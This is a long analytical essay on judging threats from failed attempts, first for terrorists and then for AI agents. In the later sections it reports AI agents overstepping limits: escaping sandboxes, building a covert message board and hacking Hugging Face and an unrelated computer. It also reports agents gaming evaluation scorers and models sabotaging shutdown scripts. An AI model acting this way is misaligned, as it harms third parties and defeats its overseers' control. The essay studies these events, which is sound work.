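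If the police had already been certain that he was serious, they would have learned only about his skill from the failure, and the danger would have fallen from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. With these numbers, a failure raises the danger if the police had thought the suspect less than about 66 per cent likely to be serious, and lowers it if they had thought him more likely than that.

The analyst in the earlier example lowered her estimate of the bomber's capability from 0.5 to 0.1 because of one dud. By this standard, that drop was much too large, and it would take eight failures in a row to justify it.

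The result depends heavily on how rarely the talkers attempt anything. If 5 per cent of them made an attempt, instead of 0.5 per cent, a failure would raise the chance that a suspect was serious to only 21 per cent, and the danger to about 7 per cent.

### An attacker who improves

The last calculation compares two attackers who both begin with a 2 per cent chance of success. One doubles his chance with each attempt, and the other never improves.

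| Attempt | Success rate if it doubles | Chance of at least one success so far | Chance if the rate stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| 4 | 16% | 27% | 8% |
| 5 | 32% | 51% | 10% |

Over five attempts, the first attacker, who is improving, has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 10 per cent chance. But the improving attacker has a 73 per cent chance of failing the first four times, and the other has a 92 per cent chance, so four failures do little to tell them apart. On the fifth attempt, the improving attacker is sixteen times as likely to succeed as the other. To find out which one she is watching, an analyst has to look at how the attempts failed, for example whether the last bomb came closer to working than the first.

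Rates don't double so neatly in real life, and most bombers don't get five tries. But an attacker's chances can rise sharply between attempts if he finds a better bomb-maker or, for an AI agent, if its developer switches to a stronger model.

### What terrorist organisations do after failing

Real organisations seem to include both kinds. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2017. It counts attacks that killed anybody as successes and the rest as failures, and uses the number of people wounded to measure how well a failed attack went.

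The last failed attack before a success wounded more people than the first, which would not happen if success were only luck. But long runs of failure were more common than they would be if every group learned steadily.

Yin and colleagues then compared the groups that eventually killed somebody with those that failed and made no further attempt for at least five years. Neither kind was rare. They had failed about equally often, and their first attempts had gone about equally well, but by the second attempt they had begun to differ. The eventual killers wounded more people than they had the first time, while the others did not improve. The eventual killers also left shorter and shorter gaps between attempts, although the early difference in timing was only just statistically significant for terrorists.

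So you can tell very little about which kind a group is from its first failure, and more from the change between the first failure and the second. This evidence has two weaknesses. The study followed organisations, whose members come and go, so it may not apply to someone working alone. And some bombers give a warning because they want to destroy property without killing anyone, so the study must have counted as failures some attacks that went as planned.

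Yin and colleagues explain the split with a simple model. An attempt has many parts, and for each part a group either reuses the best version from its last few attempts or makes a new one. A group that draws on too few past attempts keeps discarding parts that worked, so it soon stops improving. If the number of attempts it draws on is above a certain threshold, it keeps those parts and steadily improves. Two groups on either side of the threshold can look almost identical at first but perform very differently later.

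### Why incompetence is often good news

Many militants seem to be stuck below that threshold. *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise*, a 2010 Atlantic article by Byman and Christine Fair, reports that half of the Taliban's suicide bombers in Afghanistan killed only themselves. That rate had not improved in five years, despite hundreds of attacks. Some bombers died before leaving the training camp or safe house, when a farewell hug set off their vests.

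A 50 per cent success rate is still high for a bomber, and two such bombers have a 75 per cent chance of killing somebody other than themselves. But the rate stayed flat, which is what matters here. A suicide bomber can't learn from his own attack, and apparently nobody else in the Taliban was learning much from it either.

In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Michael Kenney draws on five months of interviews in Britain and Spain with militants and the officials who pursue them. He distinguishes technical knowledge, which a person can get from a manual or a class, from practical skill, which comes only from doing something repeatedly. A manual can list the steps for making a bomb, but only someone who has made several will notice that one is going wrong. The doctors behind the failed car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 had far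 more education than the petty criminals who bombed London in 2005, but they were worse at making bombs.

Learning practical skills is risky for militants. Practising with explosives may attract the police, but militants who don't practise make mistakes that the police can spot. Some training camps let students fire a weapon only on the last day, which is safer for the camp but teaches them very little. Fighting in Afghanistan or Bosnia doesn't help much either, because it doesn't teach a guerrilla how to rent a flat in a Western city without drawing attention.

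Kenney lists signs that a bomb-maker may leave: dead flowers outside a covered window, a young man's hair getting lighter, and empty hydrogen peroxide bottles in the rubbish. An amateur is more likely to leave such signs, and this can matter more than his low success rate. In the first calculation, ten attempts at 10 per cent gave a 65 per cent chance of a success. If each failure also has an even chance of leading to the attacker's arrest, the chance of a success falls to 18 per cent.

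Attackers' mistakes help the police only if the police notice them. *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?*, by the security writer Schneier, reproduces the summary of a report by Kenney, which found basic errors even in the attacks of September 2001, the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. Spanish police fined one of the Madrid bombers for a traffic offence as he drove back from collecting the explosives, and let him go.

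The political scientist John Mueller has the largest collection of American cases involving inept plotters. *The Terrorism Delusion*, his 2012 article with Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, reviews 50 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists targeted the United States or seemed to. The case studies describe nearly all of the plotters with words such as "incompetent", "amateurish" and "dopey". José Padilla, who had discussed making a radioactive bomb, apparently thought he could separate uranium by swinging it round in a pail.

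The case studies in *Terrorism Since 9/11* began as papers for a student seminar that Mueller taught in 2010, and the students followed his outline (Mueller, 2015). They may have picked up some of his scepticism, but it is hard to see how they could have described the pail differently.

By Mueller and Stewart's count, only seven of the 50 cases got as far as actual or attempted violence. Attackers killed people in three of the seven, 16 in total, and used guns each time. The bombs, which were in a shoe, in underwear and in a car in New York's Times Square, killed nobody.

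### The cost of taking every bungler seriously

When Mueller and Stewart wrote, the American government was receiving more than 5,000 "threats" a day, and the head of the FBI had ordered his agents to follow up every terrorism lead. Some agents called this "ghost chasing". New York's police hotline took tens of thousands of tips a year, and by early 2008 none had led to a terrorism arrest. Officers who investigate hopeless plotters have less time for capable ones, and MI5's experience in 2004 showed how little time a service may have to spare.

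Mueller and Stewart also worked out how many attacks the extra spending would have to stop in order to pay for itself. They put the increase in domestic security spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it cut the risk by 45 percentage points. For attacks that would each cause $500 million of damage, the sum is:

$75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.45) = 333 attacks a year

That is almost one a day. The number falls to fewer than two a year for larger attacks costing $100 billion each, but few people think the new spending prevents a catastrophe on that scale almost every year. The calculation covers the whole budget, though, so it is little help in deciding whether the police should follow up one man who has just tried to set off a bomb.

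A cruder version, in Schneier's *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11*, divides about $1 trillion of spending by 16 deaths to get $62.5 billion per life. Schneier first called this the cost per life saved, but changed "saved" to "lost" after readers objected. They were right, because nobody knows how many people would have died without the spending.

Officials may also find it hard to say publicly that an enemy is weak. In 2003 Michael Sheehan, a senior counterterrorism official in the New York police, concluded that al-Qaeda was "simply not very good". He thought Americans had underestimated it before September 2001 and overestimated it afterwards. His bosses didn't particularly disagree, but they worried that support for counterterrorism might collapse, and everyone agreed he should keep his conclusion to himself for a while.

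People determined to see a dangerous enemy can explain away any failure. If they assume without evidence that attackers fail on purpose, they will never conclude that an enemy is weak. After Faisal Shahzad's car bomb failed in Times Square in May 2010, a former prosecutor suggested that he had been "purposefully hapless" so that his friends in Pakistan could study the police response. The Cato Institute ridiculed this. Marc Trévidic had a similar theory about the Thalys attack, but he at least had some evidence, because he knew that Abaaoud could have sent more gunmen.

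### The Newburgh sting

Exaggerating a threat may do the most harm to the bunglers themselves. In 2008 the FBI was using an informant, Shaheed Hussain, to look for terrorists in mosques in upstate New York. He met James Cromitie, a small-time drug dealer with no history of violence, who pretended to be a terrorist. Hussain spent months offering him rewards, including as much as $250,000, to carry out an attack. Cromitie ranted about Jews and America but did nothing, and after six months he disappeared for so long that the FBI began to move on.

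Cromitie, unemployed and broke, got back in touch in April 2009 and agreed. Hussain had him recruit three poor men as lookouts. The FBI chose the targets, including a Jewish community centre in the Bronx, and built the fake bombs. On the night of the planned attack, Hussain had to drive the four men there because they had no transport, and arm the bomb himself because Cromitie couldn't work out how. Each man got 25 years, which was the legal minimum because the FBI had added a plan to fire missiles at military aircraft.

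Judge McMahon, who had sentenced Cromitie and the three lookouts, later cut their sentences. In the lookouts' case, *United States v. Williams* (McMahon, 2023), she wrote that "the FBI invented the conspiracy" and that nobody had been in actual danger. In *United States v. Cromitie* (McMahon, 2024), she reduced Cromitie's sentence to time served plus 90 days, after 15 years in prison, and quoted an appeal judge who had called him "comically incompetent".

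Her decision still describes his agreement to take part as "heinous", and at the original sentencing she had said the men were prepared to do real violence. The appeal court had upheld all four convictions.

The third calculation shows why a sting shouldn't be treated like an ordinary failed attempt. A failed attempt is strong evidence of intent only because people who aren't serious so rarely make one. Suppose a persistent informant with $250,000 can get half of the talkers to take part, the same share as among the serious suspects. Then the chance that a suspect who takes part is serious stays at 5 per cent. The bomb's failure is not evidence of the suspect's skill or lack of it either, since the FBI made sure that it couldn't work.

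The FBI could reply that somebody else might have offered Cromitie a real bomb, and this does happen. Najibullah Zazi and two friends went to Pakistan to join the Taliban, and al-Qaeda recruited them to bomb the New York subway instead. But Zazi had set out to fight, while Cromitie, left to himself, hid from the man who was trying to recruit him. The judge thought Cromitie would probably have lived out his life in Newburgh, perhaps going in and out of jail for petty offences.

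Not every sting is like this one. Human Rights Watch (2014) reported that informants were involved in nearly half of more than 500 federal terrorism convictions, and that in almost 30 per cent of those cases, or roughly 75, the informant played an active part in a sting. Human Rights Watch also said that many other prosecutions properly targeted people who were planning or financing attacks. In Mueller and Stewart's collection, the authorities largely created or facilitated 24 of the 50 plots. Mueller and Stewart thought that most of those plotters would never have got as far as planning an attack on their own.

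### What the sceptics concede

None of these writers thinks bunglers are harmless. Mueller and Stewart accept that at least a few of the plotters, left alone, could eventually have done serious damage on a small scale. Byman and Fair say that poorly prepared attacks won't always be bungled, and that an unskilled attacker will probably pick an undefended target. The Cato Institute's writer thought the United States lucky to have such weak enemies, but admitted that only the bomber's own mistakes had stopped the Times Square attack.

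Their critics mostly worry about how the public will interpret the message. The Week's *The comfort of incompetent terrorists* quotes the columnist Sadanand Dhume, who argued after the failed Times Square bombing that bumblers such as Shahzad "help perpetuate a false sense of security". He warned that for every Shahzad there is a Mohamed Atta, who led the September 2001 hijackers. That ratio is plainly wrong, because Mueller's collection has dozens of attackers like Shahzad and none like Atta. But Atta's group killed nearly 3,000 people, so even one attacker like him for every hundred like Shahzad would be far too many.

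In the summer of 2012, the sceptics Mueller and Stewart wrote that no terrorist had managed to set off even a primitive bomb in the United States since September 2001. Less than a year later, in April 2013, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people. *Bottom of the Barrel*, an article in Foreign Policy that month, still called them amateurs. There was some reason to, since they had no escape plan or ready cash and Dzhokhar apparently ran over his own brother.

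The number of deaths rose too. Mueller and Stewart counted 16 deaths, or about one and a half a year. Mueller (2016) later put the average since September 2001 at about seven a year. He still found the vast majority of plotters inept and gullible, and he may well have been right, but a single gunman had killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016.

An average hides such people. One of the 50 cases in the 2012 collection, the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base, accounted for 13 of the 16 deaths. An analyst who knew that the typical plotter was incompetent would have known very little about that attacker, an army psychiatrist with a gun.

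Organisations can also replace members who fail. Al-Qaeda first chose two veteran fighters, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, as pilots for the September 2001 attacks. The two men struggled even to rent a flat in California, and neither learned English or flying well enough to become a pilot. Al-Qaeda found other pilots, including Atta, who had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in the West. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar still took part in the hijackings.

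The reason so few attacks succeed is hotly debated, according to Brookings' *Why Aren't Americans More Resilient in the Face of Terrorism?* It lists good defences at home, aggressive action abroad, and terrorists who are few and incompetent as possible explanations. If good defences are the reason, a government that cuts them because its enemies look foolish will soon see more attacks succeed.

### Whose failures anyone hears about

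Famous cases can't show how often plotters who fail go on to kill someone. People remember the failed bomb in Sarajevo because Princip shot Franz Ferdinand within the hour. If 1,000 plotters bungle an attack and ten of them (1 per cent) later kill somebody, most of the books will be about those ten, and a reader could easily conclude that bunglers usually go on to kill.

Failures have received much less attention. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found no major study of failed terrorist attacks and no attempt outside the secret literature to list them all. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) calls public information the tip of the iceberg because it mostly covers attacks that happened. It also warns that success and failure can be hard to tell apart.

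Collections of failures have the opposite bias. A plotter who boasts online, trusts an informant or asks a shop to copy his jihadist video is much more likely than one who tells nobody to be caught, and so to appear in Mueller's list. The plotters on the list may therefore be clumsier than those the police never found. Mueller and Stewart reply that if many able plotters were at large, they would have done more damage by now. That is a good argument against there being many hidden terrorists, but it doesn't rule out a few.

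An analyst needs to know what proportion of people who fail once go on to succeed, and neither kind of collection provides that figure. Yin and colleagues come closest because they followed organisations through both failure and success, but those organisations were very different from a lone man with a faulty detonator.

### When a failure should lower the estimate

A failed attack is reassuring when whatever stopped the attacker will stop him again. If a bomb failed because its fuse was damp, the next fuse may be dry. A strong defence will stop him again unless he can go round it, as North Korea's hackers did when they turned from banks to cryptocurrency exchanges.

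An arrest also lowers the danger, usually more than anything else does, but only while the person is in custody. Usman Khan had served a prison sentence for a terrorism offence and was on release with an electronic tag when he killed two people near London Bridge in 2019. The New Lines Institute's *Radicalization, Tradecraft, and Counterterrorism* uses his case to show how hard it is to know when someone like him will act. An arrest doesn't stop whoever sent the attacker either, as Abaaoud's case showed.

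Sometimes people give up the aim itself. In 2001 an al-Qaeda recruiter persuaded seven men from Lackawanna, in New York State, to go to a training camp in Afghanistan. Six came home appalled by what they had found and helped talk the next group out of going. That is much better evidence of a change of aim than silence or good behaviour, because it hurt their standing with the recruiter and worked against his plans. Giving up only a method, as Hitler gave up armed coups, does not show that someone has given up the aim.

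Finally, an attacker may have no way to improve. He may be working alone, with no money, no teacher and nowhere to practise, so his tenth attempt would be no better than his first. His failures are then a good guide to his later attempts, although even a constant 10 per cent chance of success adds up if nobody stops him. According to RANE, it is extremely difficult to acquire a terrorist's skills without help, so an isolated amateur may stay an amateur for years, but that can change without warning if he meets somebody like Ramzi Yousef who can teach him.

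## What did OpenAI make of its agents' early escape attempts in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An earlier agent had tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed. OpenAI's staff saw some of what happened between those two events, and on 27 June they let a suspicious test continue. Nothing published so far shows that they thought the agents were too clumsy to be dangerous. They seem to have repaired a security fault without asking why the agents had caused it, and the people leading the repair did not know what their colleagues had already seen.

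### A failure on 8 May and a success by 26 May

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account of these events. In May and June the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, but all the agents could install software from Artifactory, a shared package store that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory had its own internet connection for fetching packages.

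On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet that it could not complete as asked, because the task referred to Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After looking for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to break into Artifactory to reach the internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI's report does not mention anyone noticing it.

Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. It thought an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. According to its recorded reasoning, it did not expect much to come of this. But on 13 May other agents found such notes and began adding their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working alone.

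By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, using some information from the message board and the same general kind of attack that had failed on 8 May. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. The technical report does not name the team or explain what it concluded.

On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task used account credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and created pages on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes this early activity as hijacking user accounts and probing the site itself for vulnerabilities. OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

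The agents went from failure to success in 18 days, and OpenAI's own training may have helped them. The company later found that agents had sometimes earned good scores by breaking into parts of their environment. One agent that had to recreate a program it could test only from outside found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack.

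### The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

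OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought that hacking was to be expected in a hacking test. If so, they had an innocent explanation for almost anything the agents did.

The agents kept their access for more than a week, until their heavy traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had created, software that let the agents run commands, and altered settings. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. They brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

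The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response.

### Back on the internet within two days

Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on 6 July. Agents succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild. By that evening they had a new message board.

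On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its system and downloaded four of its private code repositories. The company cut them off that day and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

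On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misusing Artifactory again, and on 20 July investigators linked those agents to the Hugging Face attack. The agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI told it about the link, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech, an Israeli technology news site.

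### Twelve hundred agents and no extra marks

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

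Most of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The recorded reasoning shows that agents often recognised the attack as forbidden. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Researchers disagree about what such reasoning shows, but it meets the definition of intent used here.

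The agents were also inept. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted their answers and got full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to get past the check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. OpenAI writes that the agents did all this for "no improvement on evaluation score".

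They also got in each other's way. Some set up alarms to detect the scorer, then triggered the alarms themselves and had to apologise to the board. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name. Several apparently crashed their own runs while testing new techniques. During the attack, one agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

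These blunders were mostly about the scorer and about working together, so they were little evidence of how well the agents could hack. The same agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. Anybody who had seen only the blunders might have rated their capability close to zero.

The number of agents also made an individual agent's failure rate a poor guide to the threat. If each of 700 agents had only a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was 99.9 per cent. A successful agent could then post its method for the others.

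Chance probably limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Does this count as dismissal?

The table compares the signals before the attack with the first two conditions of the three-part test: knowledge of the failure, and a threat judged low because of incompetence.

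| Signal | Did the agents fail? | Did staff know at the time? | Recorded judgement or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May: attempt to reach the internet | Yes | No evidence that they did | None |
| Late May: internet access and message board | No | Yes, one internal team | None |
| 27 June: scan of the research network | No; they had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before | Yes, but responders did not report finding that control until 5 July | Stopping the run was not required |
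| 4–5 July: crash of Artifactory | They lost their access, after nine days | Yes, including the leaders of the response | Repairs, then tests resumed |

The third condition is the easiest to meet. OpenAI's models later succeeded, and the main model in the attack had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available.

The first condition is doubtful. There is no evidence that anyone knew of the clearest failure, the attempt of 8 May, before the attack. By the time staff noticed anything, the agents were succeeding. The crash of 4 July was a blunder, but it led responders to discover a serious compromise, and they treated it as serious.

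There is no proof that the second condition was met. The advice of 27 June was that the run could continue, but it gave no reason, and nobody is on record as calling the agents incompetent.

So this case is not an example of dismissing attackers because their first attempts failed. OpenAI had less excuse than a security service that dismisses a bomber because the bomb didn't go off. Before the company restarted the tests, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet against the rules and had found them in control of a shared system.

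### Why the tests continued

A responder who saw the agents cluttering a package store with notes might still have dismissed them as a nuisance. But if he underrated the threat, he may well have underrated their intent rather than their capability, since an agent that scans a network during a hacking test could just be interpreting its task too broadly. MI5 made a similar judgement about Mohammad Sidique Khan in 2004, when it thought he was raising money rather than planning an attack.

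The evidence better supports the view that OpenAI stopped its repairs too early. On 5 and 6 July the security team quickly closed the routes that the agents had used. But the tests still contained impossible tasks, the agents still shared Artifactory, and the model's training had rewarded break-ins. OpenAI admits that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood".

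OpenAI closed the route and changed the passwords. That is a sensible response to an outside attacker, who may go elsewhere, but OpenAI was running these agents itself. One of the agents that abused Artifactory on 26 June used a research model that OpenAI put back to work on the same kind of task after the repair, and the same model led the attack in July.

In the security team's defence, the agents had exploited a real flaw in another company's software that needed fixing. The three failed attempts on 6 July suggest that the repairs stopped at least some of the old methods. OpenAI also points out that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A team repairing a software flaw has no particular reason to ask a misalignment specialist why the agent was looking for flaws.

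Poor communication explains part of the rest. One team had seen the message board in late May, nearly six weeks before the tests resumed on 7 July, and responders saw it again on 27 June. The leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July apparently heard from neither. European services had similarly held separate pieces of information about the Islamic State's plots, but these people all worked for one company. Poor communication may explain why the tests resumed, but it does not explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders investigating that day had seen the board themselves.

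According to CTech, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, and that each produced so much data that employees struggled to monitor every system in real time. That could easily explain why nobody noticed one spreadsheet agent on 8 May, but it is a weaker excuse for 27 June and 5 July, when people had already looked.

OpenAI might have reduced the load by using its own tools. It had systems that read agents' recorded reasoning, but used them mainly on its staff's coding agents rather than on research runs. It also had a system that reviewed risky actions by customers' agents, but had not applied it to the agents with the fewest restrictions. After the attack, OpenAI ran preliminary tests of that system on some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

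### The warnings by email

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the models went rogue. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). According to Marcus, the employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

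The reporters saw the emails, so this is better evidence than memories alone, and it weakens any claim that senior people had no reason to worry. But the emails were about monitoring in general and may have been written before the failed attempt of 8 May. The executives reportedly cited the release schedule, not a low opinion of the agents' skill. Their mistake may have been to take a risk they knew was real, rather than to think there was no risk.

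Marcus concludes that a greedy company made a bad choice and that its management should go. The emails support the charge that OpenAI put speed first, but they don't show that better monitoring would have changed the advice of 27 June, since monitoring worked that day and the run continued anyway.

### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It does not say which signals, or whether they should have triggered one. Axios was blunter, headlining its 2026 article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

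Hindsight matters most in judging the 8 May attempt. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs after the attack, using monitors it had improved by studying the attack. In May, the spreadsheet agent was one of a great many failures, and most of the cheating OpenAI finds is as mundane as looking up an answer on a public website. Nobody has published how many other agents tried something similar and got no further, so it is impossible to say how alarming the attempt should have been.

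OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because a person had singled it out from the other alerts. By 5 July, criticism of the response hardly depends on hindsight. Responders had confirmed that agents controlled a shared system, and they could have asked why before 7 July.

Stopping the run on 27 June might have changed nothing, because when OpenAI halted the activity on 5 July, the agents resumed it within days of the restart. An earlier halt would have helped only if someone had used the time to investigate the agents as well as the software.

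The outside investigation doesn't show what OpenAI's staff were thinking, because OpenAI chose its scope and excluded the events in May and the company's own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

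The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove anything not already public, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

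They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their report deserves some trust for listing its own weaknesses so openly, but it is about the agents.

The main source on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided is therefore OpenAI, which was explaining itself after the damage, as General Potiorek did in 1914. Better records may emerge, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could include the reason for the advice of 27 June, if anyone wrote it down.

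### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it later removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks and was adding new controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the controls would add about 20 per cent on average to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Experts told the magazine that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Pausing one test in June would presumably have been cheaper, but a company that pauses for every alert also pays for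 false alarms.

Some of the changes are ordinary security measures. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for risky work, with two separate layers of network protection, and bars the riskiest agents from reaching the internet through another service. It designed the new setup assuming that agents may break through any single barrier.

Other changes deal with the judgement that staff made on 27 June. The run continued in June because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of recorded reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

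OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors by studying this attack, so the monitors may work less well against an unfamiliar one.

The company is also adding misalignment to its plan for handling safety incidents. The new rules will specify which teams must take part and who can stop a test. They will cover attempts to get round a boundary, so a failed attempt like the one on 8 May should fall under them if someone notices it. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still deciding how serious an attempt must be to trigger each response.

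## Is an AI agent's misbehaviour a fault or an attempt?

In January 2026 an AI agent working on a hacking exercise accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times. It also found a way onto the internet, where it broke into an unrelated organisation's computer, took administrator control, collected more passwords and read one person's private information.

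The agent ran on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic discovered the break-in only that August. People interpret this kind of behaviour either as a fault, in which an agent makes an error, misreads instructions or ends up in a badly configured environment, or as an attempt, in which it pursues a goal past limits it has recognised. This run has elements of both. The agent broke its target by mistake and Anthropic's software kept it from leaving, but nothing forced it to attack somebody else's computer. In its recorded reasoning, it hardly ever considered that the computer might have nothing to do with the exercise, and never considered whether it had permission.

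The organisation suffered the same break-in whether the agent's behaviour was a fault or an attempt. If a threat score is intent multiplied by capability, a pure fault scores zero because it involves no intent, but an agent that can hack can do damage without hostile intent. The cause matters mainly because it determines what a developer should repair. A fault is reassuring only if the repair holds and the agent won't encounter a similar fault elsewhere.

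### Shutdown resistance

The best evidence for the fault reading comes from a dispute about whether models try to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, even after being told not to. The models had to solve a series of easy maths problems, requesting one at a time. Partway through, they received a message saying that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed the instruction could not hand in its answers.

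Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment in which researchers varied the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
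| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clearer instructions every time, in 500 runs each. If the models had been trying to survive, the threat to wipe and replace them should have made them resist. When Gemini failed to comply in the second version, its recorded reasoning was that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress, which suggests a more ordinary motive than survival. In 89 per cent of those failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early.

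Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But some models still resisted shutdown when Palisade clarified its instructions. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than its own. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's.

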